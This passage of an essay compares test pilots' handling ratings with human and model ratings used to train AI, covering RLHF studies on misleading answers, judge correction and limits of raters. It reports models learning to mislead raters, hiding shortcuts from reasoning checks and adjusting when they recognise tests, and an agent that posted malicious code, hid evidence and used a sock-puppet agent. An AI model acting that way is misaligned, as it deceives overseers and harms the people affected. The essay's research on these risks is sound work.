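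To compare the formats fairly, the researcher could ask every labeller afterwards whether they would accept the fix. Suppose two labellers agree on this 73 per cent of the time with the table and 80 per cent with the tree. The researcher would need about 570 independent pairs of judgments for each format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. More pairs would be needed if the same few people supplied many of the judgments.

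Measuring only agreement could make the tree look better than it is, because labellers who all miss a weakened test still agree with each other. The sample should therefore include known cheats, known breaches of permission, and honest fixes that look suspicious. It should also include some faults the tree doesn't mention, to check whether following its questions makes labellers less likely to notice other problems.

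## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI fail?

The comparison fails most seriously in training. An aircraft flies the same way whatever rating the last pilot gave it, but training changes a model in whatever way raises its ratings, which can include making its mistakes harder to notice. Labellers also often judge work they have no use for, hold different values, and know less than the model in some fields. The need for many labels is a smaller obstacle, because a model can do most of the rating and a few careful human ratings can help correct it.

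### Training a model against its raters

Engineers who modify an aircraft in response to ratings know what they changed and why. In AI training, an algorithm makes many small adjustments to the model and keeps the ones that raise the score, without anyone choosing how the model should improve.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 50 right, makes 40 mistakes that any labeller would spot, and makes 10 that look right. The labellers approve 60 answers, including 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so their false-positive rate is 20 per cent. Suppose training then removes every kind of answer they rejected and keeps the rest in the same proportions. The model now gets about 83 questions right, and the labellers approve all 17 wrong answers. Their false-positive rate has risen from 20 to 100 per cent, even though the model has improved and they are as careful as before. If convincing mistakes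 are easier to produce than right answers, further training could also increase the share of convincing mistakes.

A developer can't measure labellers' errors once and assume the figure will hold after training, because training can push a model towards the faults that labellers tend to miss. An aircraft is under no such pressure, so engineers can more safely rely on a single measurement of pilots' errors.

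Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

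| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues had based the programming reward on two simple tests because people in a trial run wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average. After training, even wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

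These results need a large caveat, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code for the story task. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not determine which answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So almost the only way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively.

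When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They then cut the stories again but kept the newer model, and its accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

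Wen and colleagues responded that the missing information was part of the design, because people who rate answers in practice also lack the time to check everything, but their paper doesn't mention it. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

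Both groups accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strongly it affects ordinary training with paid labellers. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, and Chandna and colleagues found that the model learned to answer correctly once both it and the reward model had access to the story. These results suggest that developers can weaken the incentive by giving labellers the documents, tools and time to check answers, as long as the reward model gets the same information.

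Penalties could go wrong too. Models often write out their reasoning while working on a problem, and developers can read it to look for cheating. If training penalised a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model might learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Google DeepMind reports in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it has developed a framework for analysing when developers can train on this reasoning without making it much harder for people to understand.

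A flight recorder keeps recording oscillations no matter how badly pilots rate them. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a log of its commands kept by a separate program.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, gave a much broader warning in November 2026 at the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the accompanying definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and nobody who wanted to stop them could. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of genuine help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

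Christiano's example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. The agent was trying to change the maintainer's opinion as well as the code. It hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user to make the request seem reasonable.

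The three-year forecast is one expert's judgment and doesn't follow from this incident. Christiano's narrower point in the lectures matters more for ratings. He said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. An aircraft can't detect that it is being tested. Developers can guard against gaming by keeping some evaluations out of training, but this works less well if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises an evaluation.

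### Judging work that somebody else has to use

A labeller who reads a finished answer is like an engineer who sees only an aircraft's open-loop response. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to plan a week of meals for a family with a nut allergy. The labeller sees a sensible plan, but the parent has to spend half an hour fixing three of the recipes. That work is compensation in the sense used in pilot rating scales, and the labeller has no reason to report it.

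Ratings from users can be unreliable, even though users know what they wanted and do the extra work themselves. They can misjudge even how long their own work takes, as METR's developers did. Chandna and colleagues say that training on feedback from users rather than paid labellers has already led to misleading behaviour in production systems. One likely reason is that a user who clicks a thumbs-up has rarely checked the answer and may just have enjoyed it.

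A test pilot is both a user and a trained observer who applies agreed standards. A developer could create a similar role by paying people to complete whole tasks with the model and then rate the result and their own effort separately. Part of that effort would be easier to measure than a pilot's, because the system can store every correction and follow-up message. The time people spend rereading an answer they don't quite trust would be harder to record.

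The comparison works best for conversations and for coding tools that people steer as they go, because the person and the model respond to each other much as a pilot and an aircraft do. It works less well when an agent works alone for a day and the user has little to do except check the result. The user can still rate how hard the result was to check, but checking it is more like inspecting an aircraft than flying one.

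### Disagreement worth keeping

Harper and Cooper noted that designers can build an aircraft for all trained pilots "without individual tailoring". They thought selection, training and licensing make pilots more alike, so an aircraft that handles well for one is unlikely to handle much worse for another. The scatter in pilots' ratings suggests this was a little optimistic. But those pilots at least shared the goal of completing the task without losing control of the aircraft.

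Labellers may want different things from a chatbot. Two labellers can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help a teenager hide a relationship from strict parents. If a developer trains the labellers until they give the same label, one of the two opinions disappears from the data, and the model learns the other as though everyone shared it.

It is hard to say how much disagreement comes from values. The best available figures are in JUDGE-BENCH, a large comparison of human and model judgments from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024). When people judged the safety of conversations, the kappa between one person's verdict and the group's combined verdict was only 0.27 in one set of conversations and 0.32 in another. It was 0.74 when people judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources. The paper doesn't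 attribute the low figures to values, and vague instructions or borderline conversations could also explain them.

A developer could use the pilots' methods to narrow down why two labellers disagree. Both get the same task statement and facts, and each gives reasons for their verdict. Later, each rates the item again without being told it is a repeat. If they agree on the facts but each repeats their original verdict, they probably differ in values, and more training in how to rate won't resolve the disagreement.

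Aviation also involves value judgments. The pilots who gave the abruptly rolling aircraft a 4 or a 7 disagreed about what was tolerable, and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable in a storm. A developer can similarly write a policy on when the chatbot should refuse, and ask labellers only whether an answer follows it. People with different values can agree on whether it does, and training can help them agree.

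The developer then can't tell from the raters' labels whether they think the policy is right. The developer could ask them separately and pass the answers to whoever revises the policy, instead of averaging them into the reward, which would gradually teach the model a compromise that nobody had chosen.

A chatbot can also adapt to each user, which an aircraft manufacturer can't do for each pilot. It can give short answers to people who like them and long ones to everybody else, which resolves many differences of taste. Adapting to the user doesn't help when the answer affects someone else, such as the teenager's parents.

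### Correcting a model judge with a few careful ratings

A handling test may involve half a dozen pilots and 20 configurations. No developer could brief and debrief people that thoroughly for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But a small group could rate a few hundred answers this way, and the developer could use their ratings to correct a much cheaper model judge.

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a statistical method for this called Bridge. It assumes that every answer has an underlying score *h*, which represents people's preferences. The judge's score *l* depends on *h*, but also on other features of the answer:

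*l* = β*h* + γ*x*

Here *x* is a feature such as length, γ is the effect of that feature on the judge, and β is how strongly the judge's score responds to what people like.

The analyst first works out how likely the judge is to give each possible mark, either from the model's own probabilities or by running it many times. For a yes-or-no judgment, *l* is the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". The analyst then uses the answers that people have also rated to estimate β and γ, and reverses the formula for all the other answers:

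*h* = (*l* − γ*x*) / β

Suppose the judge gives an answer an 88 per cent chance of being satisfactory, so *l* is 2. The answer is 200 words longer than average. The human ratings show that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the judge's score, and that β is 2. Then *h* is (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.5. If the boundary between "no" and "yes" is at 0, the chance that a person would find the answer satisfactory is about 62 per cent.

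Bridge also suits ordinal scales with more steps. For a ten-point scale, it would estimate the nine boundaries between ratings from the data, without assuming they are equally far apart, much as McDonnell's survey estimated the widths of its categories.

Polo and colleagues tested the method on six model judges and two collections of AI answers, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. The corrected judgments matched people's more often, and the probabilities were closer to how often people gave each mark. Even a simple version that ignored features such as length made better predictions.

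However, the method can correct only for the features that the analyst includes. Like an ordinary reward model, it gives each answer a single score, which hides disagreement. Polo and colleagues deliberately correct the judge towards human preferences, whether or not these are sound. If human ratings and the judge's scores favour long answers equally, the correction leaves that bias in place.

JUDGE-BENCH shows how much the need for correction varies between tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues compared labels from 11 models with human labels in 20 datasets, with more than 70,000 items in total. The table gives kappa for two of the models and, where the paper reports it, for one person against the group.

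| What people judged | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary items | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |
| Following instructions, items meant to mislead a judge | 0.58 | 0.20 | – |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Safety in medical conversations | 0.01 | −0.02 | – |
| Safety in general conversations | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

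GPT-4o agreed with the group of human raters almost as well as a single person did on summaries, but its agreement on the safety of general conversations was worse than chance. This is partly because models often refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers substituted random ratings. But random ratings would bring kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, close to 0, so something else must have pushed it below 0. The models may have applied a different standard of safety from the human raters.

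These models are all old now, and current ones may judge better. The advice to check a judge against human labels for each new task still makes sense, because results on one task poorly predicted results on the next. On graded scales, the models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and they did better on human-written text than on machine-written text. The careful ratings should therefore come from experts where the subject needs them, and should cover the kind of AI output the judge will score.

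The human ratings used to correct an AI judge need regular replacement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.26 lower on the misleading items than on the ordinary ones, and Mixtral's was 0.52 lower. Training against a judge tends to produce answers that the judge overrates, so a correction based on answers from before training may be wrong by the end of it. A developer can have people rate a fresh sample after each round, much as pilots fly an aircraft again after engineers alter its controls.

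### When the model knows more than the rater

A test pilot can judge an aircraft's handling without understanding how engineers designed the control system, because an aircraft that competent pilots can't control handles badly by definition. But a model's proof may be right even if a competent mathematician can't follow it.

Models now outperform most of their raters in some fields, including parts of mathematics and programming. According to Field, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared people supervising such models to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

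Wen and colleagues' human study shows that a much smaller gap can cause trouble. The faults in their code affect the explanation of why the models became misleading, but people still misjudged the answers they read. With the reward model built for the story task, people's error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. They were experienced readers and earned more for correct decisions, but they had only three minutes, while the people who produced the dataset's answer key had no time limit.

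More raters wouldn't fix this. If three people each have a 41.5 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority verdict will be right only about 37 per cent of the time. A decision tree that asked them whether the answer is correct wouldn't help either. Bridge would adjust a model judge to share their mistakes. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree only because they have similar biases.

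Structured rating is still useful for the parts of the work that people can judge. Someone who can't assess an agent's code may be able to tell from the log whether the agent used a forbidden account and whether its report matches what it did. Users can say whether they understood the agent's explanation and how long it took them to act on it. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can confirm that each step follows, while a person checks that the theorem is the one they asked for.

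A developer could find where raters stop being reliable by mixing in problems of increasing difficulty whose answers are known. It could then stop using labels for problems at or above the difficulty where raters do little better than chance. Raters would also need a "can't tell" option, separate from the middle of the scale, so that a guess isn't mistaken for a judgment that the answer is mediocre.

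Other AI models could help people evaluate harder tasks by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating it. Wen and colleagues recommend more research on such help, but noted in 2024 that most studies hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

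Better rating procedures can't supply knowledge that raters and their tools lack. If nobody can check an answer even with unlimited time, a high rating shows only that people found it convincing, and training on that rating will make later answers more convincing whether or not they are right.
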